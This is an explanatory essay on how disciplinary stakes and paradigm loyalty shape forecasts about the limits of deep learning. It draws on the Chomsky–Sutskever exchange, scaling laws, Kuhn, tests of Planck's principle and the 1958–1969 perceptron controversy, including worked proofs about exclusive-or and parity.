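# Research Loyalties and Predictions of Deep Learning's Limits

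## How a researcher can have a stake in a forecast about neural networks

A neural network is a computer system of many simple connected units that learns a task from examples rather than following rules somebody wrote down. For more than half a century, some researchers have forecast what such systems will never do, and others have forecast that larger ones will do nearly everything a mind can. Forecasters on both sides have often had a disciplinary stake in the answer, meaning something to gain or lose in skills, funding, students or standing if the forecast came true. Paradigm loyalty, a related idea, is continued commitment to a research approach beyond what the evidence at the time compels. A paradigm here, in the historian Thomas Kuhn's sense, is the set of methods, model problems and standards that a research community shares.

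Two readings of ChatGPT, the conversational program OpenAI released in November 2022, drew very different forecasts from the same evidence. In the New York Times essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that a child can build a grammar from very little data because an innate "universal grammar" restricts the languages it can learn. They held that ChatGPT has no such restriction and learns languages humans cannot learn as easily as those they can, so the predictions of machine learning systems "will always be superficial and dubious". They suggested that such a program might well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate", but they reported no test of this.

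Later the same month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, took the other side in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Sutskever disputed the claim that a system trained to predict the next piece of text can at best equal the people who wrote it. He argued that predicting text well requires understanding whatever produced it, including people's thoughts and feelings, and that a good enough network could then work out how a person wiser than any real one would act. He still thought it quite likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, would need something beyond the current paradigm.

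Chomsky and Sutskever agreed that ChatGPT predicts text but disagreed about what good prediction requires. Chomsky had spent his career on a theory of innate grammar, and Sutskever had helped found OpenAI, which sold ChatGPT.

### The schools

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules for manipulating them. A symbolic program for language might use a dictionary and a grammar to work out the structure of a sentence one rule at a time. Its builders can see why it gave an answer, but they have to write the rules.

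In a neural network, each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable connection strengths, called weights or parameters, adds up the results and passes a number on. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Connectionism is the programme of explaining or building minds using such networks.

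Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers of units, has dominated AI since about 2012. Richard Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) illustrates the change with computer vision, where early programs searched images for edges and other shapes that researchers had specified, while deep networks keep only a few built-in assumptions, such as that a pattern is the same wherever it appears. An assumption that makes a learning system prefer some generalisations to others is called an inductive bias. Much of the disagreement between the schools is about how many inductive biases a system needs and who should supply them.

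A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that developers train first to predict text and then, usually, on instructions and tasks. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Scaling means improving such a model by adding parameters, data or computation while changing the method little. Scaling proponents expect this to take AI most or all of the way to general intelligence.

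Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic components. For instance, a network might turn an English question into a formula and pass it to a program that does the logic. The definition is loose enough that an LLM that calls a calculator arguably qualifies, which makes some forecasts about "pure" neural networks hard to score.

### What a forecaster can gain or lose

A researcher's most obvious stake is in their own skills. In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Most computer-chess researchers had worked on methods that drew on human understanding of the game, and by Sutton's account they took the defeat badly and said that brute-force search was not a general strategy. Sutton made his own career in general-purpose learning methods, so his account comes from the winning side. Skills can also make researchers optimistic.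 *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds computer systems for human language. Some described scaling as a reliable and fairly easy recipe, while a minority found its results surprising and the engineering hard, and also gave the work a higher status.

Funders reward confidence in whatever they count as progress. One interviewee recalled that DARPA, the American defence research agency, once paid for "crazy" ideas that might become breakthroughs, but after 2001 wanted to see metrics every year. Some participants said neural networks retreated until 2011 because there was too little money for ideas that didn't produce quick scores. So the same incentive that encouraged pessimism about networks in those years encourages optimism about them once they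 have the best scores. A university group that cannot afford large models has a different stake, in forecasts that size will matter less. In *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2024), Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues drew on the history of machine translation to argue that disparities in scale are temporary. Many of their colleagues would welcome that conclusion, which may also be correct.

Supervising students adds time pressure to these interests, because a doctorate takes years and a method can fall out of use sooner. The supervisor of a thesis on a problem that the next model may solve has reason to hope that it won't, and NLP researchers in an oral history by Quanta Magazine (2025) describe how that shock affected people. Supervisors who work on the dominant method have the opposite incentive. Participants told Gururaja and colleagues that shared software had cut the time a new student needs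 to get started from six months to a few weeks. The interviewers call such tools implicit funding because they make work they don't support require relatively more resources.

A researcher with a theory of how the mind works can have a stake in a forecast even when no money is involved. If a general learner can master grammar from text, one argument for an innate grammar is weakened. It keeps some force because Chomsky's claim is about children, who learn from very little language, while an LLM reads vastly more. Connectionists also have a theory at stake. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, the pseudonymous writer Gwern credits a few connectionist pioneers with the idea that intelligence is simple units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at sufficient scale. A lasting plateau in performance as networks are scaled up would count against that idea.

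Researchers can also have a stake in a forecast because they have published it. Withdrawing it means admitting a mistake in public, whether the forecast was optimistic or pessimistic about neural networks. Gwern did so after expecting the gains from scale to tail off by about 100 billion parameters, when GPT-3 passed that size with no sign of the gains slowing.

Researchers' standing also depends on what they think their colleagues believe, and they can be badly wrong about that. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed 327 active NLP authors in May and June of that year. Only 17% agreed that scaling up established techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree. A researcher who adjusted a forecast that summer to fit the perceived majority view could easily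 have moved it away from what most colleagues believed.

### Three kinds of limit claim

A limit claim is a statement that a class of systems cannot, or will not by some date, do a stated thing. Some limit claims are theorems. For example, in a network where every unit only adds up weighted inputs, the first layer turns an input x into W₁x, where W₁ is the table of that layer's weights. The second layer turns this into W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, the output of a single layer with weights W₂W₁. A hundred such layers can therefore compute nothing that a single layer cannot, and no amount of training data will change that. The proof covers only networks of this kind, so it does not apply to practical deep networks, which have a non-linear step between layers.

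Other claims about limits describe present systems. Patel told Sutskever that the models of early 2023 seemed bad at multi-step reasoning. Sutskever replied that they were bad at it when they had to answer at once but quite good when they could write out their steps, and that he expected better models and special training to help. The first part of his reply concerns how to run the test, while the second is a forecast that an accurate report of a weakness in 2023 does not settle.

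Anyone can check a forecast that names an outcome and a date. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 30% of respondents expected an "NLP winter" within ten years, in which funding and jobs would fall to half their peak or less. And 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results in linguistics or cognitive science from the preceding fifty years. This surprised the surveyors, who doubted that the most-cited systems of 2022 would meet that criterion. Respondents split evenly on whether explicit representations of linguistic structure will be necessary to solve "some important" problems in practice. That item has no date and no list of problems, so no observation in any given year can refute it.

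Forecasters often mix different kinds of claim. Chomsky and colleagues wrote that machine understanding "has not and will not" arrive, and submitted that it "cannot", as long as programs like ChatGPT dominate AI. Their sentence combines a report, an undated forecast and a claim of impossibility, but the essay contains no proof of impossibility. Sutskever was similarly inexact when he declined to say how long AGI would take. He remarked that optimists who work on a technology tend to underestimate the time it needs.

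### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling proponents have one piece of evidence with numbers in it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and measured how well each predicted text. At every point in a passage a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came, and the measure of the model is the average over all tokens. For models with ample data the results fitted a simple curve:

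L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions), and N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. The loss is therefore proportional to N^(−0.076). Multiplying N by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, which cuts it by about 16%.

On this curve, a model with 46 million parameters has a loss of 3, so it gives the true next token a geometric average probability of about one in twenty. At 460 million parameters, the loss is 2.52 and the probability is about one in twelve. Halving the loss takes roughly nine thousand times as many parameters. By contrast, the shape of the network had only a slight effect, even when Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40.

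The curve is a fit to measurements, so extending it to larger models is a forecast. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end of their range but noted that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Later treatments account for this flattening. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a constant floor, so that scale reduces only the part of the loss above it, and treats the law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

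Even a perfect law of this form would not settle the main dispute, because the average loss over tokens does not determine which abilities a model has. If one token in ten thousand depends on doing a sum correctly, a model that goes from giving those tokens a probability of 1% to giving them 99% has more or less learned arithmetic, yet its average loss has fallen by less than 0.0005. Predicting punctuation better could lower the loss by far more.

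GPT-3 showed the gap between predicting a model's loss and predicting its abilities. Its loss fell about where the earlier curve put it, but Gwern was surprised that the model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which could not be predicted from the curve. He asked how anyone was to predict "what emerges when", and he expected much more to come. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that larger models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. It sets out the enthusiasts' argument, which starts from the claim that loss will keep falling, and disputes what follows from that claim. Forecasting reasoning or understanding from falling loss requires a further premise about what a system needs in order to predict well, and in 2020 there was little direct evidence for or against that premise. Forecasters usually drew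 it from what they already believed about minds, and this is where a stake can most influence a forecast.

### Two cautions

A researcher's motive for making an argument does not show that the argument is wrong. Gwern dismissed AI researchers' comments on the risks of AI as meaningless because, he said, they would say the same things in public whether the scaling hypothesis were true or false. If he was right about them, their bare assurances carry no information, and it is reasonable to ask how far to discount such testimony. But readers can still check the steps in their arguments. Other researchers can also test the scaling law. All ten of its authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, a company with much to gain from the curve, but others could train models and fit their own curves. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) recounts that Hoffmann and colleagues did so in 2022 and again found a power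 law, with different coefficients.

The other caution is that people may choose a field because of what they already believe, in which case a match between their field and their forecast is not evidence of pressure. One participant told Gururaja and colleagues that peers from linguistics departments had left NLP because the focus on machine learning alienated them. After such departures, the people who remain are friendlier to machine learning on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. Similarly, in the survey by Michael and colleagues, 82% of respondents in universities thought that private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of those in industry. Employment may have shaped those opinions, or the opinions may have influenced where people chose to work, and a one-time survey cannot separate the two.

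## Theories of why scientists resist new paradigms, and tests of them

Trust in a method, rather than money or pride, can keep researchers loyal to it. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that scientists who work within a paradigm come to trust that it will solve its remaining problems. That trust makes them good at their work but slow to abandon the paradigm. Later researchers tried to measure this resistance by studying whether older scientists resist new theories more than younger ones do, and what happens to a subfield after its leading figure dies.

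### Kuhn's account of scientific change

Kuhn called the everyday work of an established field normal science. Scientists doing it take the paradigm for granted and solve puzzles within it. Astronomers who followed Ptolemy, for example, accepted that the heavens turn around the earth and spent centuries adjusting his system to reduce small gaps between its predictions and the positions they observed, trying another adjustment whenever one failed.

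Scientists often fail at first to see an anomaly, a result that violates the expectations they draw from their paradigm. Kuhn illustrated this with an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman showed playing cards to people, briefly at first and then for gradually longer. Some of the cards were impossible, such as a black four of hearts. At short exposures, people confidently called this card the four of hearts or the four of spades. With longer looks they became uneasy, and most eventually saw what was wrong, but a few never did. Even at forty times the exposure that people needed for ordinary cards, more than 10% of the impossible cards went unrecognised.

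A crisis begins when anomalies persist and scientists lose confidence that the paradigm can handle them. By the early sixteenth century, a growing number of Europe's best astronomers had reached that point with Ptolemy's system. Correcting one discrepancy tended to produce another, and the system's complexity was growing much faster than its accuracy. But Kuhn thought scientists do not give up a paradigm until they have another to replace it. Every theory fits the data imperfectly, so if every failure justified rejection, scientists would have to reject every theory.

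Supporters of an old paradigm and supporters of its rival disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, so counting solved problems can't settle their dispute. Many of Newton's critics wanted a theory of motion to explain what causes gravity. Newton's theory did not, and once physicists accepted it they stopped asking. Chemists who believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston could explain why metals resemble one another, an explanation chemists lost when they adopted Lavoisier's oxygen theory. Kuhn called this lack of a common standard incommensurability. The dispute over ChatGPT is partly similar, because Chomsky wanted an account of how children learn language from so little, while Sutskever was asking what a good enough predictor of text could do.

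Neither side can therefore prove its case to the other, and Kuhn compared changing sides to a conversion. A new paradigm has usually solved only a few problems at first, so its early supporters have to bet on what it will do later. Kuhn conceded that their motives are sometimes suspect, but he did not think this mattered much if they were competent, because they would improve the paradigm until others had better reasons to accept it.

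### The use of resistance

Kuhn also thought that resistance does some good. If scientists dropped a paradigm at the first sign of trouble, they would never push it far enough to find out where it fails. They also need precise expectations to notice that something has gone wrong. Kuhn's example is nuclear fission. Researchers had spent almost five years bombarding uranium with neutrons, expecting products close to uranium in weight. In 1939, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported that chemical tests pointed to barium, a much lighter element, but wrote that as "nuclear chemists" they could not yet accept a result that contradicted all previous experience. The barium came from uranium nuclei that had split. Researchers' expectations delayed this discovery, but without such detailed chemistry they would have had no anomaly to explain.

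The drawback is that some people resist for too long. Joseph Priestley, who had isolated oxygen himself, never accepted the oxygen theory. Kuhn was willing to call that unreasonable, but he denied that resistance becomes illogical or unscientific at any point. This makes his account hard to apply to an ongoing dispute, where useful persistence and paradigm loyalty look much the same from outside.

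### Planck, Barber and Lakatos

The physicist Max Planck was more pessimistic. He wrote in his autobiography that a new scientific truth does not win by persuading its opponents, who "eventually die" and leave the field to younger people already used to the idea. *Water ascent in trees and lianas*, a review in plant physiology, connects the remark with Planck's 1879 dissertation on thermodynamics, which by his own account had no impact on physicists. He said that Hermann von Helmholtz seemed not to have read it and that Gustav Kirchhoff rejected it. But Helmholtz soon came to see the importance of the underlying ideas, so Planck's own story includes an exception to his claim.

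Kuhn thought that most scientists can be persuaded eventually, although he quoted Planck's remark and is often cited in support of it. He noted that few of Lavoisier's contemporaries hesitated for more than a decade. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier goes further and treats Priestley as a rare exception. He says plate tectonics went from speculation to textbook example in about a dozen years because scientists change their minds when the arguments are good.

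In "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery" (1961), the sociologist Bernard Barber listed age as a source of resistance, along with scientists' theoretical and methodological commitments, religious beliefs, professional standing, specialisation and rivalry between schools. Kuhn illustrates the effect of standing with a story about the physicist Lord Rayleigh, whose name was accidentally left off a paper he submitted to the British Association. The association at first rejected the paper as the work of a crank, then accepted it with profuse apologies when it learned who had written it.

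Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, wanted a way to judge the research instead of the researchers. In "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970), he described a research programme as having a hard core of assumptions that its members refuse to give up and auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when predictions fail. He called a programme progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of these turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures afterwards. Kuhn's history of optics includes an example of a successful new prediction. Siméon Poisson, an opponent of the wave theory of light, showed that it implied a white spot at the centre of a disc's shadow, which he thought absurd. Augustin Fresnel then demonstrated the spot, and French resistance to the theory collapsed.

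Lakatos's test applies to both sides of the argument about neural networks. The scaling curve of Kaplan and colleagues passes a modest version of it, because GPT-3's loss was close to what the curve predicted. The abilities that surprised Gwern are not evidence for the curve, because nobody had derived them from it. A critic who responds to every success by naming another task that machines cannot do, without a theory that identifies the task beforehand, is making what Lakatos called a degenerating adjustment. So is an enthusiast who keeps postponing the predicted date. Lakatos thought people could stay with a degenerating programme, since it might recover, as long as they admitted how badly it was doing.

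### Does age predict who resists?

If Planck was right, older scientists should be less willing than younger ones to accept a new theory. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested this in "Planck's Principle" (1978) by examining how British scientists responded to Darwin between 1859, when *On the Origin of Species* appeared, and 1869. Hektoen International, a medical humanities journal, apparently describing this study, reports that age had no influence on whether the 78 scientists in the sample accepted evolution. Other writers cite the study as confirming Planck, because those who rejected Darwin's theory were on average about ten years older than those who accepted it.

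These readings are closer than they sound. For example, if one scientist in ten held out, the holdouts were ten years older than the rest on average, and the standard deviation of everyone's age was twelve years, then age would account for 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² / 12², or about 6%, of the variation in who accepted the theory. The last holdouts can therefore be noticeably old even when age barely helps predict whether a scientist will accept a theory. Only a small minority actually held out, so most of the change within those ten years came from living scientists changing their minds.

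Studies of other episodes disagree about whether younger scientists accept new theories sooner. H. Gilman McCann, in *Chemistry Transformed* (1978), found that the earliest converts to the oxygen theory, between 1772 and 1777, were middle-aged men with close ties to Lavoisier. Younger chemists tended to convert more readily only after 1785. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* (2025) describes a study in which older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, arguably because secure jobs made it safer for them to hold an unorthodox view. It also cites a review of the quantitative research that judged the evidence for Planck's principle "generally mixed".

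Young scientists seem more willing to try new ideas. Jay Bhattacharya and Mikko Packalen searched biomedical papers for newly coined terms and found that researchers early in their careers used newer ideas more often on average, according to Diverse: Issues In Higher Education. But using a new idea in a paper is a much smaller step than abandoning an old theory. A researcher whose reputation isn't tied to the old theory also has less to lose by abandoning it, so the apparent effect of age may partly come from having less at stake.

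### What happens when a star scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's remark more literally. From 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the workforce, they identified the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The median age at death was 61. For each scientist, they took the papers from the last five years of life on which the scientist was last author, since the last author in the life sciences is normally the head of the laboratory. They used a search algorithm to collect other papers on the same subject, and treated each collection as a small subfield. The algorithm compares keywords, titles and abstracts, and does not use citations or collaborations.

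This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They matched these with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive, and estimated

effect = (change after the death in subfields that lost a star) − (change over the same period in the matched subfields)

The two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths, and the subtraction removes anything that affected both equally, such as the general growth in publishing. The total number of papers rose by about 5%, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no change. Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while papers by other scientists rose by 8.6%. That gap kept widening, and after five years the increase from other scientists had fully offset the decline among the co-authors.

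The additional papers were also unusually highly cited. The number of papers by non-collaborators that ranked among the most-cited 1% of the literature rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. Most of the growth came from researchers who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive. They worked on the subfield's mainstream questions but tended to cite more recent work and draw on literature from outside it.

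Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been keeping outsiders out. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on a grant review panel in their last five years, and another three had edited journals. The increase was concentrated in subfields whose star had been especially eminent, which suggests that outsiders did not want to challenge someone of that standing. There was weaker evidence that surviving colleagues had an effect, since newcomers entered less where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or received a large share of the funding. *Is novel research worth doing?*, an analysis of peer review at 49 journals, likewise found no substantial bias against novel papers among reviewers, though it notes that funding competitions tend to select against novelty.

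In the working paper version of their article, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". That judgement concerns who publishes in a subfield and doesn't show that the stars were wrong. The newcomers rarely overturned what the subfield already believed. The economists say biomedical researchers have been doing normal science since molecular biologists settled on a unifying theory, so the deaths are evidence about competition within a paradigm but provide very little evidence of how one paradigm replaces another. They also warn against applying the result to fields where people collaborate differently. Deep learning, in which a few large teams train the biggest models, may well be such a field.

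### Does the scheme fit AI?

AI has had stretches of normal science. In the 1980s, software firms used fairly routine methods to build simple expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The researchers who described scaling to Gururaja and colleagues as a reliable recipe were also describing normal science. On the whole, though, AI looks more like a field in the period Kuhn described before the first shared paradigm, when rival schools keep questioning each other's foundations. Symbolic AI and connectionism have coexisted since the 1950s, so a defender of either could be resisting a new paradigm or could just belong to a long-standing school.

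A crisis in AI is also hard to define. Defining it as the point when failures become impossible to ignore is circular if the only evidence for this is that people have stopped ignoring them.

Another objection is that AI is partly engineering. Kuhn contrasted scientists, who can choose problems that the available tools are likely to solve, with engineers, who have to work on whatever urgently needs a solution. Engineers also have customers, who can see whether a translation is readable without belonging to any school of thought. A working system can therefore settle disputes that argument cannot, as brute-force search did in 1997 when it beat the world chess champion, which some people had said it would never do.

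Pessimistic predictions are easier to refute than optimistic ones, because one working system disproves the claim that no such system can exist, while the absence of a system disproves an optimistic forecast only if the forecaster gave a date. Even when a system succeeds, researchers can disagree about what its success shows. The chess researchers in Sutton's account could still deny that brute-force search was a general strategy, because a chess match could not test that.

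### How scientific controversies close

Sociologists of science call this remaining room for argument interpretative flexibility. Olazaran (1991), in the Edinburgh doctoral thesis *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, uses the term for the idea that people can always, in principle, interpret a scientific result in more than one way. A determined critic can question the instrument, the sample or some background assumption. For example, if a language model gets a sum wrong, one researcher may conclude that it cannot reason and another that the test should have let it write out the steps.

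In practice such arguments do end, and sociologists call this closure. Olazaran, drawing on Harry Collins and Bruno Latour, argues that experiments are not enough to produce it. Each side also uses rhetoric and tries to win over colleagues, funders and users of its methods, until one side can no longer compete. Students then learn the winning interpretation as fact, and the losing one becomes hard to defend even where it is logically tenable. Collins compared established knowledge to a ship in a bottle, because once the ship is finished it is hard to believe it was ever a bundle of sticks.

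Olazaran also argues that the winners' technical superiority results from the closure of a controversy and so cannot be its cause. His own case makes this hard to accept in full. The controversy over neural networks closed against them in the late 1960s and reopened in the 1980s, and he writes that back-propagation, a technique for training networks with several layers, finally triggered the reopening. Researchers had gained allies and money by then, but they could also build things they could not build before. Kuhn rejected the more radical conclusions that others in science studies drew in his name, according to an encyclopedia article quoted by the education writer Stephen Downes.

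This objection doesn't rule out a more modest version of the argument. When the evidence doesn't settle a question, money and allies can determine which side can keep investigating it. The losing side may then lack the means to produce results that would reopen the dispute, so its silence is only weak evidence that it was wrong.

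## The perceptron controversy, 1958–1969

The controversy that Olazaran studied began with the perceptron, a neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. In 1969 the critics Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines cannot do at a practical size. The proofs are still valid, but Minsky and Papert also guessed, incorrectly, that research on networks with more trainable layers would be unproductive.

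### Rosenblatt's machine

The first perceptron machine, the Mark 1, had a "retina" of 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit received signals from up to 40 sensors through fixed connections. These connections were arranged at random because Rosenblatt believed that the brain's finer wiring was random too. Only the connections from association units to response units could change, and each of these was an electrical dial turned by a motor. According to Olazaran, the machine took up a whole room.

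A response unit compares the sum of its weighted inputs with a threshold. If the inputs v₁, v₂, … are each 0 or 1, the weights are w₁, w₂, … and the threshold is θ, then

output = 1 if w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

When the machine gives an output o to a training pattern whose right answer is t, each weight changes by

Δw = η(t − o)v

where η is a small positive number. If the answer was right, t − o is zero and nothing changes. Suppose that a unit with a threshold of 1 has two active inputs, each with a weight of 0.4, and should fire. The total is 0.8, so it doesn't. With η at 0.2, both weights rise to 0.6, the total becomes 1.2, and next time the unit fires.

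Rosenblatt claimed that if some set of weights classifies every example correctly, this rule will find such a set after a finite number of corrections. The proof is short if the threshold is treated as one more weight, η is 1 and the weights start at zero. Each correction moves the weight vector at least some fixed distance γ in the direction of a correct solution, so after n corrections its length is at least nγ. Each correction also adds at most R² to its squared length, where R is the length of the longest input, so after n corrections its length is at most R√n. Therefore nγ ≤ R√n, which means n is at most (R/γ)². Minsky told an interviewer that he hadn't believed the claim at first, and that he admired Rosenblatt for guessing it.

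### Claims and money

The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for the Mark 1, presented the project to the press in Washington in July 1958. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Reporters saw a simulation on an IBM computer, which learned to detect whether a square was on the left or the right of its field and got 97 out of 100 right. Olazaran points out that the perceptron grouped patterns by how much they overlapped on the retina. If the experimenters had scattered triangles and squares of similar size at random, it could not have told them apart.

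Rosenblatt was partly responsible for the excitement. He told reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and in 1959 he wrote that his machine was capable of original ideas. In his 1962 book he compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds". The same book lists fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a network efficiently and how to separate a figure from its background. He called the second problem, along with abstract concepts, the "most baffling" obstacle to progress.

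Symbolic AI had similar publicity. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it.

Rosenblatt had two main rivals in building neural networks. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University built a machine called Madaline, and Charles Rosen's group at Stanford Research Institute (SRI) built Minos with money from the US Army. All three competed for defence money with symbolic AI, which had a richer funder in the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA). Marvin Denicoff, who managed grants at ONR, told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000 when ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA's money went mainly to MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and these centres also had the best access to computers.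 A Cornell colleague recalled that Rosenblatt once had hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants, which is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figures unless Rosenblatt had other sources of money.

### Why one unit cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. For a single threshold unit to compute it, the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ would have to satisfy four inequalities:

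- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 < θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ ≥ θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ ≥ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ < θ.

Adding the middle two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. Since θ is positive, 2θ is greater than θ, which contradicts the last inequality. No weights can therefore satisfy all the inequalities, so no amount of training can find them.

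One extra unit between the inputs and the output removes the problem. This unit fires only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. If the inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weights of 1, the totals for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the output unit then fires only when exactly one input is 1. Researchers knew this well before 1969. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show the limits of single-layer networks and recommended networks with more layers. Hawkins added that nobody had found a general way to train the units in between.

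### Parity and connectedness

Minsky and Papert studied a more powerful machine than a single threshold unit. It has a layer of association units, each of which can compute any function of the retina points connected to it, and one output unit that adds their weighted results and applies a threshold. The machine's order, as they defined it, is the largest number of points connected to any one association unit. The three-unit solution to exclusive-or is in effect a machine of order two, so it's misleading to say that the book proved perceptrons unable to compute exclusive-or. The theorems concern how the order has to grow as the retina gets larger.

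Parity is whether the number of active points is odd, and for two points it is the same as exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved that a machine that computes parity on n points must have order n, so at least one association unit must be connected to the entire retina. Shuffling the points does not change parity, so if a machine of order k works, averaging its total over all possible shuffles gives another machine that works. The new total depends only on m, the number of active points, and is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. To compute parity correctly, this polynomial must be below the threshold for m = 0, reach it for m = 1, fall below it again for m = 2, and so on, crossing it n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross a fixed level at most k times, so k must be at least n. On the Mark 1's retina, one association unit would have needed connections to all 400 sensors, ten times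 the number available to it.

The order needed to tell whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece, also grows without limit as the retina gets larger. Minsky and Papert put it at many hundreds of points for a retina of 100 by 100. They had a simpler proof for machines whose association units each cover only a small circle of the retina. It uses four long figures that differ only at their ends, which are too far apart for any unit to cover both. The first figure is in two pieces. Changing either end alone makes it connected, but changing both leaves it in two pieces. If s is the total for the first figure, and the two changes add a and b to it, the machine must satisfy s < θ, s + a ≥ θ, s + b ≥ θ and s + a + b < θ. As with exclusive-or, these conditions contradict each other.

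An ordinary computer program can easily tell whether a figure is connected. It marks one black square, then that square's black neighbours, then theirs, and finally checks whether any black square is still unmarked. Minsky and Papert emphasized this contrast with perceptrons. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in a 1970 review that people can't see parity or connectedness at a glance either. The book's cover showed two spirals, one connected and one not, and Block said it was virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. Rosenblatt wanted a model of human perception, so for him a failure that people share was no objection. It mattered more to anyone who wanted to build a useful machine, such as the Army, which paid SRI to classify map symbols and aerial photographs of tanks.

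### The forecast

None of these theorems covers a network in which several layers can learn. The book discusses such networks in only a few sentences near the end. Minsky and Papert wrote that they saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, to carry over to machines with many layers. They called confirming or rejecting "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" an important research problem, and they allowed that somebody might discover a powerful convergence theorem.

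They had some technical grounds for this. If every layer has a limited order, the whole network has one too, so it can't compute parity on a large enough retina. If the order is unlimited, the network can compute anything, and mathematicians have little left to prove about it. But the second point is only about what mathematicians can prove, and gives no reason to think such a network couldn't learn something useful from examples. Nobody in 1969 had a good enough training method to find out.

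The forecast is hard to score strictly because it had no date and no definition of "sterile". Back-propagation, which revived the field in the 1980s, generalises a rule that Widrow and his student Marcian Hoff had published in 1960. Back-propagation had no guarantee like Rosenblatt's, so Minsky and Papert were right to doubt that his theorem would carry over to more layers, though wrong that adding them would be fruitless.

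### What Minsky and Papert wanted

Minsky and Papert had both worked on neural networks before they became critics. Minsky had been a classmate of Rosenblatt's at the Bronx High School of Science, and people who attended conferences around 1960 remembered the public quarrels between Minsky and Rosenblatt as entertainment. Rosen of SRI, a rival of Minsky's, guessed that Minsky resented Rosenblatt's fame in a field Minsky had abandoned without much success.

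The critics themselves provide better evidence. Their 1969 book describes a "therapeutic compulsion" to stop a holistic misconception from spreading through engineering and AI. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 neural network researchers were seeking money for bigger machines but didn't seem to be getting anywhere. He said that was when he and Papert set out to determine what such machines could do. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) conceded that "some hostility" lay behind the research. He said that part of their drive came from seeing money and effort wasted on misguided attempts to put such networks to practical use.

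Papert also said that most of the motivation lay elsewhere. He said that he and Minsky wanted to ask what networks are good for rather than whether they are good. For example, a small perceptron can easily tell triangles from squares but needs to be very large to judge connectedness, and they wanted a theory of tasks that would explain the difference. He noted that more than half of the book consists of findings in the perceptron's favour, and recalled that some conjectures took years to prove or refute. This effort suggests that they were not only trying to damage a competitor.

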